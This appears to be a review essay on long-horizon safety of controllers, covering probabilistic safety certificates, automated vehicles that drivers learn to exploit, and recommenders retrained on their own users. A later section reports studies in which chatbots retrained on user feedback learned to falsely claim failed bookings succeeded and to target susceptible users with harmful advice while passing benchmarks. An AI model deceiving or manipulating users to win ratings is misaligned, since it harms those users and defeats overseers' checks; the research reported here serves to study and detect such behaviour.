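Wang and colleagues don't explain why the average in the trap system fell short of the required 0.9. The most likely reason is that no action can satisfy the rule inside the trap. F is far below 0.9 there, so the rule requires it to rise. But the control has no effect in the trap, and F can't be expected to rise on its own, because the window keeps moving forward and taking in more time at its far end. According to the 2021 paper, a permitted action always exists where the control can change F, but that condition isn't met in the trap. If 11% of the runs ended in the trap with F near 0, and F averaged 0.9 in the rest, the overall average would be 0.89 × 0.9, or about 0.8.

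The time between decisions may also have contributed. The theorem assumes continuous correction, but between two decisions noise moves the state by a standard deviation of 0.63, which is more than the width of the trap. F may also have been too low at the start. If it described the system with no control and the constant drift printed in the paper, it would be about 83% at x = 3. Chance alone is a weaker explanation, because a result of 0.8 from 50 runs would be more than two standard errors below a true value of 0.9.

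Strictly speaking, the first system has this problem too, though the trap makes it easier to see. Once a run has left the safe region, F is 0 there and at every nearby state, so no action can change it at that instant, but the rule requires it to rise. With Gaussian noise and a control of limited strength, some runs always leave, so the theorem's second condition can't hold exactly in every run. Wang and colleagues also define another kind of F, the probability of returning to the safe region within the window, which could be used in those runs, but the theorem covers only one kind at a time. And if the harm is a crash, a run can't return, so the average falls as more runs crash.

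### One window or all of them

Even if runs do recover and the guarantee holds, it applies to each window separately. A system that runs for 1,000 units of time passes through 100 windows of length 10, each with at least a 90% chance of safety. If the windows were independent and each had exactly a 90% chance, the chance of staying safe in all 100 would be 0.9^100, or about 0.003%.

The windows aren't independent, and the guarantee barely constrains the share of runs that never fail. If the same tenth of the runs fails in every window, 90% never fail. If a different tenth fails in each window and then recovers, every run has failed at least once by the end of the tenth window. In both cases, the average share of runs that avoid failure in a window is 0.9.

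An engineer who cares about the whole 1,000 units can lower ε to about 0.001, which would give a 90% chance over 100 independent windows. Or she can set H to 1,000, which makes F harder to compute in advance but adds no work at each decision. In either case, F has to start above the threshold, and for a long window it may not.

No controller can limit the risk of leaving a bounded safe region over an infinite time window if the noise is Gaussian. Suppose the region is eight standard deviations wide, measured by the noise in one step. Even a controller that aimed for the exact centre at every step would have a 0.006% chance of missing the region each time. Any controller's chance of staying inside is therefore at most 53% after 10,000 steps and 0.2% after 100,000, and it eventually falls to zero.

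For a different class of systems, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Roughly, if there is no such set, then from every safe state some finite series of disturbances leads out of the safe region. Under their conditions, the chance of such a series is at least some fixed positive number, whichever safe state the system is in. The system faces that chance repeatedly, so it eventually leaves the safe region.

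The doubling system from the last section, which is safe up to |x| = 10, shows how sharp this result is when a random disturbance is added to each step. If the disturbance never exceeds 0.5 in size, the interval |x| ≤ 0.5 is a robust invariant set, and a controller can keep the state there for ever. If the disturbance can take any value up to 0.6, no such set exists. Every fixed rule that responds smoothly to the state then has zero chance of keeping the system safe for ever, even if disturbances above 0.5 happen only once in a million steps.

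The theorem applies to systems that move in discrete steps according to a known, continuous formula. The disturbances must be independent draws from one distribution on a bounded set, and they must be able to fall near any point of that set. The safe region must be closed and bounded. Gaussian noise does not meet these conditions because it is unbounded, and neither does the safe region x ≥ 1 in the simulations above, which has no upper bound.

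The restriction to bounded regions is necessary. Suppose x grows by 1 at each step, plus a disturbance anywhere between −2 and 2, and the system is safe while x is at least 1. A long enough series of large negative disturbances would push x below 1 from any starting point, so there is no robust invariant set. But because x grows on average, the system may move far enough from the boundary that it never returns, so it has a positive chance of staying safe forever. The same is true of the first simulated system with Gaussian noise, no control and a constant drift of 2, which has an 86% chance of never reaching the boundary when it starts from x = 3.

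Wu and colleagues also give a method based on their theorem. An engineer first computes a robust invariant set, then uses recorded disturbances to find starting states from which the system will probably reach that set within K steps without leaving the safe region. If each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, the probability of staying safe forever is at least (1 − ε)^K, or about 90% when ε = 0.01 and K = 10. The risk stops accumulating once the system is inside the set, which serves the same purpose as the terminal set of a short plan.

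She doesn't need to know how likely each disturbance is. She needs (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + n) records, where n is the number of adjustable coefficients in the certificate and δ is the chance that the records are misleading. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and n = 20, that is about 5,400 records.

### When nobody knows the model

Wu and colleagues' method still requires the formula for the system's motion, and Wang and colleagues' method requires both that formula and the strength of the noise. This is the most serious objection to certificates of this kind, because a precise F gives no protection if it is for the wrong system.

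*Control-Oriented Learning on the Fly* (Ornik, Israel and Topcu, 2017) considers a controller that knows almost nothing about the system it controls, such as an aircraft that has just lost a wing. The old model no longer applies, and the controller has only one flight to learn a new one. The algorithm briefly varies each control by a small amount, called a "wiggle", and measures how the aircraft's motion changes. The paper assumes that the controls affect the motion linearly, so a few wiggles are enough to estimate the effect of every possible control. The algorithm then picks the control that looks best, holds it briefly and repeats the process.

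They prove that the chosen control can come as close as the designer likes to the one that looks best at that moment, if the wiggles are short enough. The wiggles may have to be very short. For example, suppose a system has one control, and the drift, the control's effect and the rates at which they vary with the state are all at most 1. To guarantee an error below 0.1 in the estimated motion with wiggles of size 0.1, each wiggle can last at most about 0.00015 units of time.

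The designer has to choose a "goodness function", which determines which action looks best. For the aircraft, Ornik and colleagues consider both the slope and the speed of the descent, which can favour different actions. Suppose the aircraft is 1,000 metres up and can either fly forward at 100 metres per second while sinking at 5 metres per second, or fly forward at 50 while sinking at 4. The first option has the shallower slope and takes the aircraft 20 kilometres in 200 seconds. The second has the slower descent, so it keeps the aircraft in the air for 250 seconds but takes it only 12.5 kilometres.

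The proofs cover only how good the present move looks. Ornik and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that, unknown to its designer, can move only along a certain curve. The algorithm would choose the direction that at first leads away from the forbidden region, even though the curve later bends into it. Wiggles can therefore supply the part of the certificate that concerns the immediate effect of each action, but not F, which depends on places where the system has never been.

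Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) assume more knowledge of the system and prove a stronger result in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*. They assume that the form of the model is known but the value of one parameter, such as the friction of an icy road, is not. The controller keeps a probability distribution over the possible values and updates it with each measurement. It applies nearly the same one-step rule, but replaces F with the probability of long-term safety averaged over that distribution. They prove that the expected value of this average stays at or above 1 − ε, again provided that it starts above that level and the controller can always satisfy the rule.

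Wang and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated car that had to keep to its lane on ice. Two other predictive controllers failed when they planned 10 steps (two seconds) ahead, and needed 20. The new controller stayed above the required 90% safety probability at every planning horizon tried, in a test with 30 runs. The researchers then varied the road, the initial estimate of friction, the measurement noise and the permitted distance from the centre of the lane, which gave 108 settings. In 71 of these, every method's safety probability was below 0.3. They classed those settings as infeasible because the car was not safe enough at the start for the theorem to apply. The new controller reached the required level in the other 37, so it worked well where its conditions held, but they held in only about a third of the settings tested.

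The average over beliefs can also hide a danger. Suppose the controller is 95% sure that the road is dry, where the car's chance of staying safe is 99%, and 5% sure that it is icy, where the chance is 20%. The average is 95%, comfortably above the threshold, even if the road is in fact icy. Measurements will correct the belief, but the average will then drop suddenly, and there may be no action that makes up for the drop, as the rule requires.

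The controller has a second, slower loop. Before a run, a language model turns the user's instructions into settings for the fast loop, including the safe region and the initial belief about friction. After the run, the model revises these settings using the recorded data and the user's latest comments. In one test, users insisted that an icy road was dry. With three different language models, the car stayed within 3 metres of the lane's centre for 94% to 100% of the time in the first run. In the second run it did so the whole time, although the users repeated their mistake. These figures can't confirm a guarantee about staying safe throughout a run, because they measure shares of time and a car can crash even if it leaves the road only briefly.

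The theorem covers the fast loop and assumes a fixed safe region. If the slow loop widens the permitted distance from the centre of the lane from 3 metres to 10, the fast loop keeps the car within the wider region just as reliably, even if there is a ditch at 5 metres. The theorem also assumes that the unknown parameter is fixed. This is reasonably accurate for friction, because careful driving doesn't make ice more slippery. Other drivers can change their behaviour in response to the car, so a certificate that covered them would need a model of how they respond.

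## Automated vehicles and drivers who learn that the vehicle always yields

Zhang and colleagues modeled how human drivers respond to an automated vehicle they meet on a paved road barely wide enough for both, with gravel on either side. The vehicle keeps a distance that would be safe whatever the driver did, so in practice it always gives way. In one simulated setting, giving way is the safer choice in every encounter, whether or not the driver is polite. But as drivers learn that the vehicle will move aside, the encounters become riskier than they were at the start.

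### A model of drivers who adapt

The driver and the vehicle each enter an encounter with either a cooperative or an aggressive intention. A cooperative party slows down so that both can pass on the paved road, and an aggressive one keeps its speed. If the driver is aggressive and the vehicle cooperative, the driver takes the middle of the road and the vehicle drives slowly on the gravel. Random errors, which grow with speed, can also push either one onto the gravel, where it may crash if it is going too fast.

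Each side's reward is the distance it covers minus the cost of its fuel. The risk is the probability that either of them crashes during the encounter. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues call type A, the simulation gives these values:

| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Driver cooperates | driver's reward 65.51, risk 0.00078 | driver's reward 17.93, risk 0.00109 |
| Driver is aggressive | driver's reward 96.80, risk 0.00109 | driver's reward −69.23, risk 0.00147 |

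The drivers in the model respond only to their reward. This is reasonable because no driver would notice the added risk from aggression towards a yielding vehicle, which is about one extra crash in 3,200 encounters. Even a company that counted crashes across its fleet would need about 150,000 encounters of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Drivers also change slowly. One polite vehicle doesn't alter a driver's habits, but a long series of them does. Suppose the vehicle yields in a share a of encounters. From the table, cooperation then earns the driver more than aggression by

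A = a·(65.51 − 96.80) + (1 − a)·(17.93 + 69.23) = 87.16 − 118.45·a

If h is the share of drivers who cooperate, and drivers copy others who earn more, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = A·h·(1 − h)

For a vehicle that always yields, a = 1 and A = −31.29. The rate is negative whenever h is between 0 and 1, so cooperation keeps falling towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove this as a lemma for the copying rule and for mixtures of it with two other standard rules. The sign of A determines the direction of change in all of them. They assume that aggression pays better than cooperation against a vehicle that yields, and worse against one that doesn't.

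Under the copying rule, the odds that a driver cooperates shrink by the same factor in every period. If 90% of drivers cooperate at first, the odds are 9 to 1. If the odds then halve each period, fewer than 1% of drivers still cooperate after ten periods. The model doesn't specify the length of a period, so a company can't use the lemma to predict whether this decline will take months or decades.

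In type A, the risk is 40% higher once every driver exploits the vehicle. But this depends on the setting:

| Type | Example | Risk if both cooperate | Risk if the driver exploits a yielding vehicle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Junction with stop signs | 0.00078 | 0.00109 | +40% |
| B | Narrow road with falling rocks | 0.00147 | 0.00134 | −9% |
| C | Changing lanes | 0.00058 | 0.00073 | +26% |
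| D | Changing lanes at high speed | 0.00057 | 0.00044 | −23% |

The examples are only illustrations, because all the numbers come from the narrow road, with different speeds, fuel costs and random errors. The errors are larger in types B and D, which probably explains why exploitation lowers the risk there. Two vehicles that pass side by side both drive close to the gravel, and large errors often push them onto it. If one takes the middle and the other crawls, a crash is less likely.

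### Yielding in three encounters out of four

In type A, the driver's advantage from cooperation is zero when a = 0.736. If the vehicle yields more often than that, aggression pays better, and if it yields less often, cooperation does. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a vehicle that yields most of the time but not always. For type A, it sets

a = 0.736 − G·(1 − h)

where G is a positive constant, so the vehicle yields less often when more drivers are aggressive. They prove that in the long run every driver cooperates. The risk is then 0.736 × 0.00078 + 0.264 × 0.00109, or about 0.00086. This is a fifth lower than with a vehicle that always yields, and it reduces the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 encounters from 66% to 58%. A risk of 0.00078 isn't achievable in the long run, because it would require a vehicle that always yields and drivers who never take advantage of it.

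In the simulation of type A, the proposed strategy is at first riskier than always yielding. Initially, 90% of drivers cooperate and G is 1, so the vehicle yields in 64% of encounters. The resulting risk is 0.00093, which is higher than both the 0.00081 for a vehicle that always yields and the long-run limit of 0.0009. A company that compared the two vehicles in a short trial would therefore choose the one that always yields, although it becomes the more dangerous of the two over time.

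Adjusting to h also protects against errors in estimating the threshold. Suppose the engineers mistakenly believe the threshold is 0.80 and build a vehicle that yields in a fixed 80% of encounters. Every driver would eventually become aggressive, and the risk would be 0.00117, higher than if the vehicle always yielded. If the vehicle instead adjusts to h with G = 1, only about 6% of drivers end up aggressive.

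The benefit varies across the other types. In type D, always yielding already gives the lowest risk and the highest combined reward. In type B, the company can raise the combined reward from 69 to 86 by accepting a risk of 0.0014 instead of 0.00134. The vehicle can then yield in 46% of encounters, and every driver cooperates. In type C, a driver who meets an aggressive vehicle loses almost nothing by being aggressive too. The vehicle would have to be aggressive in about 99% of encounters to make drivers cooperate, and this would lower the risk by less than 1%.

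The vehicle can still use a short-horizon controller within each encounter. The choice between two such controllers, made before the encounter begins, accounts for long-term effects and requires only the reward and risk tables and an estimate of h. As with the value functions in earlier sections, the engineers do the long-term reasoning in advance.

A company might still be reluctant to build a car that ignores its safety distance in one encounter out of four. Each time, the car runs 40% more risk with a cooperative driver in return for better behaviour from other drivers later. If most automated cars on the road belong to competitors and always yield, those drivers may never improve. A penalty for aggressive driving could achieve more. In type A, any penalty worth more than 31.29 to the driver would make cooperation the better choice even if the vehicle always yielded.

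All of these results come from simulations with modelled drivers. Zhang and colleagues note that their agents have only two intentions, which never change during an encounter, and that the rewards and risks stay fixed. Their simulation counts only crashes on the gravel, not collisions between the two vehicles.

### Experiments with people

Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which programs that always cooperated joined networks of people. Most people eventually stopped cooperating with the programs. This result fits the lemma, but the experiment did not involve driving.

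The driving study in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, described in the first section, tested the opposite kind of car, one designed to make people yield. The car chose its moves on the assumption that the driver would always respond in the way that earned the most points. Participants practised alone until they reached expert-level scores, to limit the effect of growing skill. In-person drivers still got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first in all three settings. Online participants passed the car more often by the end on the highway and at the intersection, but the change on the roundabout wasn't significant because few people had yielded there at the start.

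The same paper reports a drone study that is closer to the case of the yielding vehicle. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks for a tower while a drone crossed their path. They met each of two drones 25 times. One drone flew forward to make the person wait, but always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. The researchers noticed that people insisted on going first more often as they got used to this drone. The drone spent more time backing off in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09, apparently from a one-sided test).

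The other drone switched at random between backing off early and backing off late. It spent significantly less time in reverse, which suggests that it kept more influence. It resembled Zhang and colleagues' strategy in that people could no longer count on it to yield, but it worked by leaving them unsure whether it would avoid a collision. With only 25 encounters, the study can't show whether people would eventually have learned to deal with this drone too.

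A controller that learns from its partner's responses is another option, if it can learn fast enough. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, paired 58 people with each other and with algorithms in four simple games of 50 to 57 rounds. The participants didn't know whether their partner was a person, and their pay depended on their score. One game was chicken, in which each player earns 0.84 if both give way. If only one gives way, that player earns 0.33 and the other earns 1. If neither gives way, both earn nothing. These rewards rank in the same order as in type A, and Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 67%.

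Many learning algorithms need thousands of rounds to do well in such games. A newer one, S++, chooses among several ready-made strategies, some that lead and some that follow. When two copies of S++ played the game of chicken, both started with bullying strategies and learned to cooperate only after these failed, sometimes after more than 50 rounds. Across the four games, S++ earned about as much with people as people earned with each other, while an older algorithm earned less. So an algorithm can adapt to people within a realistic number of encounters. But almost all the participants were graduate students and postdocs, and the games measured only earnings, not rare harms that the players couldn't see.

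### When a safety system gives way for the driver

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) studied what happens when a car's safety system gives way on the driver's behalf. In the experiment, 150 pairs of people drove small robot cars over the internet. In each of ten rounds, the two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road. A driver earned up to $1.50 per round for reaching the other end quickly, and nothing after a crash. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75%, so the fair solution was to take turns.

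With manual driving and no way to communicate, exactly one driver gave way in 34.6% of rounds. That share fell to 4.7% when both cars had autosteering, which swerved off the road at the last moment if the driver didn't. Drivers who could send each other short messages took turns in 24.7% of rounds with manual driving, but never with autosteering. With automatic braking, which stopped the car but left the driver to decide who should go first, the share of rounds in which one driver gave way rose to 48.6%.

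In 15 further pairs, the researchers switched autosteering off after five rounds and told the drivers. They found no significant increase in giving way over the remaining five rounds. With so few pairs, they could have missed a modest recovery, but the drivers clearly didn't return to normal immediately.

These results support only part of Zhang and colleagues' argument. They show that people stop giving way when a machine does it for them, but they don't show that risk rises, because both drivers were human and autosteering reduced crashes. The experiment also suggests that drivers can adapt faster than they do in the model. The drivers knew in advance what the cars would do, and the researchers found no sign of gradual change over the rounds. Drivers who read about cautious automated cars in the news might likewise need only a few encounters before they take advantage of them.

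A later experiment tested whether the result depends on people knowing that the cars are real. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, assigned 120 pairs to either robot cars or virtual ones. None of the 60 pairs with autosteering took turns in either environment. When people steered for themselves and had no messages, they crashed in 18.7% of rounds with virtual cars but only 11.3% with real ones. Results from driving simulators, including the study of the car that tried to make people yield, may therefore not carry over exactly to real roads.

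### Control theory for partners who adapt

Zhang and colleagues' vehicle works towards a target that its designers calculated in advance from fixed tables. Brown, Papadimitriou and Rougharden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, study a harder problem, in which the costs can change from round to round and the controller learns them only afterwards. In round t the controller chooses an action x_t, and the partner's behaviour changes from y_{t−1} to

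y_t = D(x_t, y_{t−1})

The controller then incurs a loss f_t(y_t). The loss functions can change in any way between rounds, as long as each is convex and not too steep. The *regret* after T rounds is the controller's total loss minus the total it would have had if the partner had shown the single best fixed behaviour in every round:

Regret = Σ f_t(y_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y)

Brown and colleagues' algorithm plans only one round ahead. In each round, a standard learning method uses past losses to choose a target for the partner's behaviour, close to the current behaviour. The controller then takes the action that moves the partner to the target. Brown and colleagues prove that the regret over T rounds is at most a constant times √T, so the guaranteed average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed behaviour, and the largest possible gap halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

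The proof requires *local controllability*, which means that the controller can move the partner's behaviour a little in any direction each round. It must be able to move the behaviour by any amount up to a fixed fraction ρ, between 0 and 1, of the distance from the current behaviour to the nearest limit of what is possible. For example, if 40% of drivers cooperate and ρ is 0.1, the nearest limit is 0%, so the vehicle must be able to bring the next round's share to any value between 36% and 44%. The regret bound grows as ρ gets smaller.

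Some condition of this kind is necessary. Brown and colleagues prove that if, in some range of behaviours, no action keeps the partner near its current behaviour, then for some losses any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T. A vehicle that must always yield is in this position, because in Zhang and colleagues' model it has only one action, and that action makes cooperation fall. A vehicle that may choose how often to yield can make cooperation rise, fall or stay the same, so it meets the condition if each round changes the drivers only slightly. A rule that makes every encounter as safe as possible can therefore remove the controller's only means of influencing later ones.

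The theorem doesn't cover Zhang and colleagues' case as it stands, because its losses depend only on the partner's behaviour, while the risk of a crash also depends on what the vehicle does. Brown and colleagues handle some problems of this kind with substitute losses. In one such problem, the controller plays repeated games against an opponent who learns by small steps towards higher payoffs. The regret is then of order √T plus two terms, one reflecting how much the controller's own moves affect its reward and the other how much the opponent's payoffs change from round to round. If the payoffs keep changing by a fixed amount each round, the second term grows in proportion to T.

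The basic algorithm must also be given D, the rule by which the partner adapts. Brown and colleagues give a version that learns D through small test actions. This version requires D to stay the same over time and the controller to start with an action that keeps the partner's behaviour nearly constant. In type A, that action would be to yield in about 74% of encounters.

Outside shocks can also change the partner's behaviour. With ρ = 0.1, the guarantee holds only if each shock moves that behaviour by less than about 9% of the distance to the edge. When 40% of drivers cooperate, that is 3.6 percentage points, so a popular video about how to bully robot taxis might exceed the limit. With larger shocks, regret can grow in proportion to T in the worst case, even if the shocks are small in total. Even when regret is low, the controller can incur large losses in the early rounds while it is still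 learning, so low regret doesn't guarantee safety.

Local controllability also requires that the controller can reverse a change in behaviour. In the 2023 experiment, drivers quickly stopped giving way when autosteering came on halfway through, but five rounds without it did not detectably restore the behaviour. If drivers on real roads are as slow to change back, ρ is close to zero and the regret bound is too large to be useful.

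## Recommender systems retrained on their own users

In the last section, an automated vehicle followed a fixed rule while the drivers around it changed. A recommender system, which chooses the next video, song or news story for a user, changes too, because its owner regularly retrains it on users' responses to its earlier choices. This retraining can lead it to steer users over the long run, even though it picks one item at a time and never plans ahead.

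### How greedy choices add up to a long-term plan

Many recommenders predict a long-term metric for each item they could show, such as how many more minutes the user will watch in this session, and then show the item with the highest prediction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives YouTube's 2016 recommender as an example. Such a system looks myopic because it compares single items, not sequences of items.

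But the minutes that follow an item also depend on what the system shows next. Let Q(s, a) be the total minutes that follow if the system shows item a to a user in state s and then keeps choosing as it does now. When the owner deploys the system, records what happens and retrains the predictor, the new predictor estimates Q for the rule the system was just following. The system then improves on that rule by picking the item with the highest estimated Q.

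Carroll and colleagues point out that repeating these steps amounts to policy iteration, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Policy iteration measures how well each action does under the current policy, switches to the best one in every state, and repeats. A round never lowers the expected total, whatever state the user is in. If the number of possible policies is finite, the process ends at a policy that no other beats, including those found by planning far ahead.

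Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of a recommender retrained on its own users is the longest horizon in its metric. Some people who build recommenders already knew this informally, but Carroll and colleagues knew of no published proof, so they wrote one. Rosolia and Borrelli's learning controller used a similar principle: it planned a few steps ahead and used earlier runs to evaluate what came after. Its designers wanted it to reach the long-run optimum, whereas a recommender's owner may not know that the system is approaching one.

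### Two states and two retrainings

Suppose a user is either casual (state C) or hooked (state H), and the system can show ordinary content or bait. In C, ordinary content yields 10 minutes of viewing and the user stays in C, while bait yields 8 minutes and moves the user to H. In H, ordinary content yields 5 minutes and bait yields 20, and the user stays in H either way. The discount is 0.5, so each item counts half as much as the one before. The discounted total equals the expected minutes of viewing to the end of the session if the user leaves after each item with probability one half.

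The system starts with ordinary content in both states. A user in C is then worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20, and a user in H is worth 10. Bait in C scores 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 13. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Choice | Score under the original policy | Score after the first retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content in C | 20 | 20 |
| Bait in C | 13 | 28 |
| Ordinary content in H | 10 | 25 |
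| Bait in H | 25 | 40 |

At the first retraining, the system keeps ordinary content in C, where ordinary content scores 20 and bait 13, but switches to bait in H, where bait scores 25 and ordinary content 10. This raises the value of a user in H from 10 to 40, so bait in C then scores 8 + 0.5 × 40 = 28, against 20 for ordinary content. The second retraining therefore makes the system bait casual users too, and further retraining changes nothing.

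Although every choice was greedy, the system gives up 2 minutes now for more later because its training data already included the later minutes. A reviewer who checked what the system showed casual users after the first retraining would have found nothing wrong.

A system scored only on immediate yield never baits casual users (state C), however often its owner retrains it, because baiting them yields 8 and not baiting them yields 10. It does bait users who are already hooked, because that yields 20 instead of 5. Casual users lose this protection if the metric gives even a little weight to later yield. With these numbers, baiting them scores higher once the discount factor exceeds 1/6, which corresponds to an average session of only 1.2 items.

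### What the argument assumes

The predictor has to be accurate for every choice, including those the system rarely makes. If the system shows only ordinary content and never experiments, no casual user sees bait or becomes hooked that way, so the data may never show how bait would score. The system therefore needs to explore, for example by occasionally showing a random item. If it shows the other kind of content one time in twenty, the scores shift slightly, but bait in C still scores higher after the second retraining, by about 27 to 20. Exploring improves predictions, so platforms have good reason to do it and can't rely on a lack of data about bait to keep users safe.

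The predictor must also be able to distinguish casual users from hooked ones, for example by their viewing history, and users must respond the same way from one round to the next. Old data can slow the process. If the owner pools old and new records, bait in C wins only once nearly half the records of that choice date from after the first retraining.

Carroll and colleagues add that long-term metrics are hard to predict, conditions on real platforms change, and platforms often filter and rearrange recommendations for variety. They knew of no study of how much these factors weaken the effect. The argument shows which way retraining pushes a system, but not how far any real platform has gone.

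### Longer and shorter metrics

Scoring a system on immediate yield isn't always safer. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait scores higher than ordinary news at first but leaves users disillusioned, so they engage less with everything afterwards. A system scored on immediate yield always chooses clickbait, while one scored over a longer period stops doing so. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer metric can also reward a system for building addictive habits, which take many steps to form. No choice of horizon is certain to remove every incentive to influence users.

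They also prove that a long enough horizon can make influence optimal. The theorem covers a user who can change once and never change back, in a system without randomness. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy brings about the change when the horizon is long enough. In the two-state example, these averages are 20 and 10.

The scores don't show whether the change is bad for the user. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one loses the system 100 points, and each later one gains it 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them therefore scores highest by converting him if it has at least three steps. Asking Bob afterwards doesn't help, because by then he approves. Carroll and colleagues compare eight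 ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each one either permits influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be practical.

### Selection by an outer loop

A learner scored only on immediate results can still end up shaping future ones if an outside process selects for long-term results. Suppose a platform tests two versions of the immediate-yield system, one with a flaw that makes it show bait in C. Over ten items, starting with a casual user, the version without the flaw collects 100 minutes and the flawed one collects 8 + 9 × 20 = 188, so a platform that chooses the version with the higher total will keep the flawed one.

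Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of selection in 2020 with small learners. Their outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, the learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised its immediate reward by half a point but lowered its next reward by a full point. Constant cooperation therefore earned more than constant defection, but a learner trained only on the present reward should defect. The researchers wanted this short-sighted choice, as they did with the button in the first section.

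Simple learners almost always defected without an outer loop, but they often cooperated when population-based training was the outer loop, especially when the population was large and the intervals between copying were short. Each learner's score at the end of an interval depended partly on its own earlier moves, so the outer loop favoured learners that had given up points earlier. In a prediction test, a poor prediction of one quantity made another easier to predict at the next step, and the outer loop again favoured learners that made the poor prediction.

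A learner with a discount of zero can behave non-myopically even without an outer loop. Under these conditions, a Q-learning algorithm, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It couldn't observe its previous move. Since moves tend to repeat, it could attribute the reward for having cooperated earlier to cooperating now.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing readers a story increased their interest in similar stories, and readers used the service more often when the top story interested them more. Because the simulation included these effects, readers changed under any recommender. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests shifted further and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The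 outer loop increased these shifts only when accuracy was above 60%, and reduced them when accuracy was low.

*Context swapping* is meant to counter the effect by moving the learners between several copies of the environment. With enough copies, no learner spends more than one step in the same copy before the outer loop compares the learners. A learner that cooperates then helps whichever learner comes next and gains no advantage itself. In the small tests, context swapping mostly brought cooperation back to near its level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with only ten learners and a comparison after every step. The method didn't work well in the news simulation.

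On a real platform, swapping would mean judging each version only on users it hasn't shaped. This wouldn't prevent the policy iteration that Carroll and colleagues describe, because every version there learns to predict a metric that includes the long-term effects.

The essay *Non-myopia stories* suggests that engineers can act as an outer loop when they adjust a training set-up and keep whatever performs best. It leaves open whether this selection is strong enough to matter. The risk is probably greater when a company chooses between versions by how many users each retains over several months, because it then selects directly for long-term effects.

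### Language models trained on user feedback

Developers can retrain chatbots on users' ratings in the same way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. Gemma-2 models of several sizes also became more harmful.

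In a simulated therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use or theft. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their background information and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Each of these conversations consisted of a single exchange, so the chatbot couldn't have been working towards a later reward. The susceptible users were like users already in state H, because a system scored on immediate yield baits those users at once.

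The experiment doesn't show whether retraining would also make more users susceptible, because each conversation started with a new simulated user. Williams and colleagues also trained over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer horizons are harmless.

When 2% of users were susceptible, the retrained model scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, so these tests did not detect the problem. Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. With this filtering, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce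 the harmful therapy advice, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data.

In a later test with real people, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares three versions of a chatbot whose training gave different weights to a prediction of whether users would give a message a "Love" reaction. The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Versions that gave the prediction more weight received more Love reactions, but the one that gave it the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. A higher reaction rate doesn't show whether the users changed, and a single comparison can't show the effects of repeated retraining.

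Users can also exploit the loop. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model spread false information.

### Controllers with a long-term target

A platform can also use retraining's opposite number, a controller that holds the recommender to a long-term target. Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, developed three. The platform receives T requests one at a time and must answer each before it sees the next. It wants high engagement, with u_t the engagement from request t, but also a total of at least τ of something else, such as exposure for local musicians. If s_t is the progress after t requests and φ is the penalty for each unit missing at the end, the platform tries to maximise

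Σ u_t − φ · max(0, τ − s_T)

The *myopic controller* treats every request as if it were the last, with the target scaled to the share of requests so far. At request t it maximises

u_t − φ · max(0, (t/T) · τ − s_t)

Suppose a music service expects 10 requests in the afternoon and 10 in the evening, and must play a local song for at least 10 of the 20. Each local song reduces listening by 5 minutes in the afternoon but only 1 minute in the evening. The best plan is to play all 10 local songs in the evening, which loses 10 minutes in total. If the penalty φ is 20, the myopic controller plays a local song at every second request, because it counts the penalty whenever it falls behind schedule. It meets the target but loses 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30 minutes. If φ is only 2, avoiding the penalty isn't worth losing 5 minutes, so the controller waits until the evening and matches the best plan.

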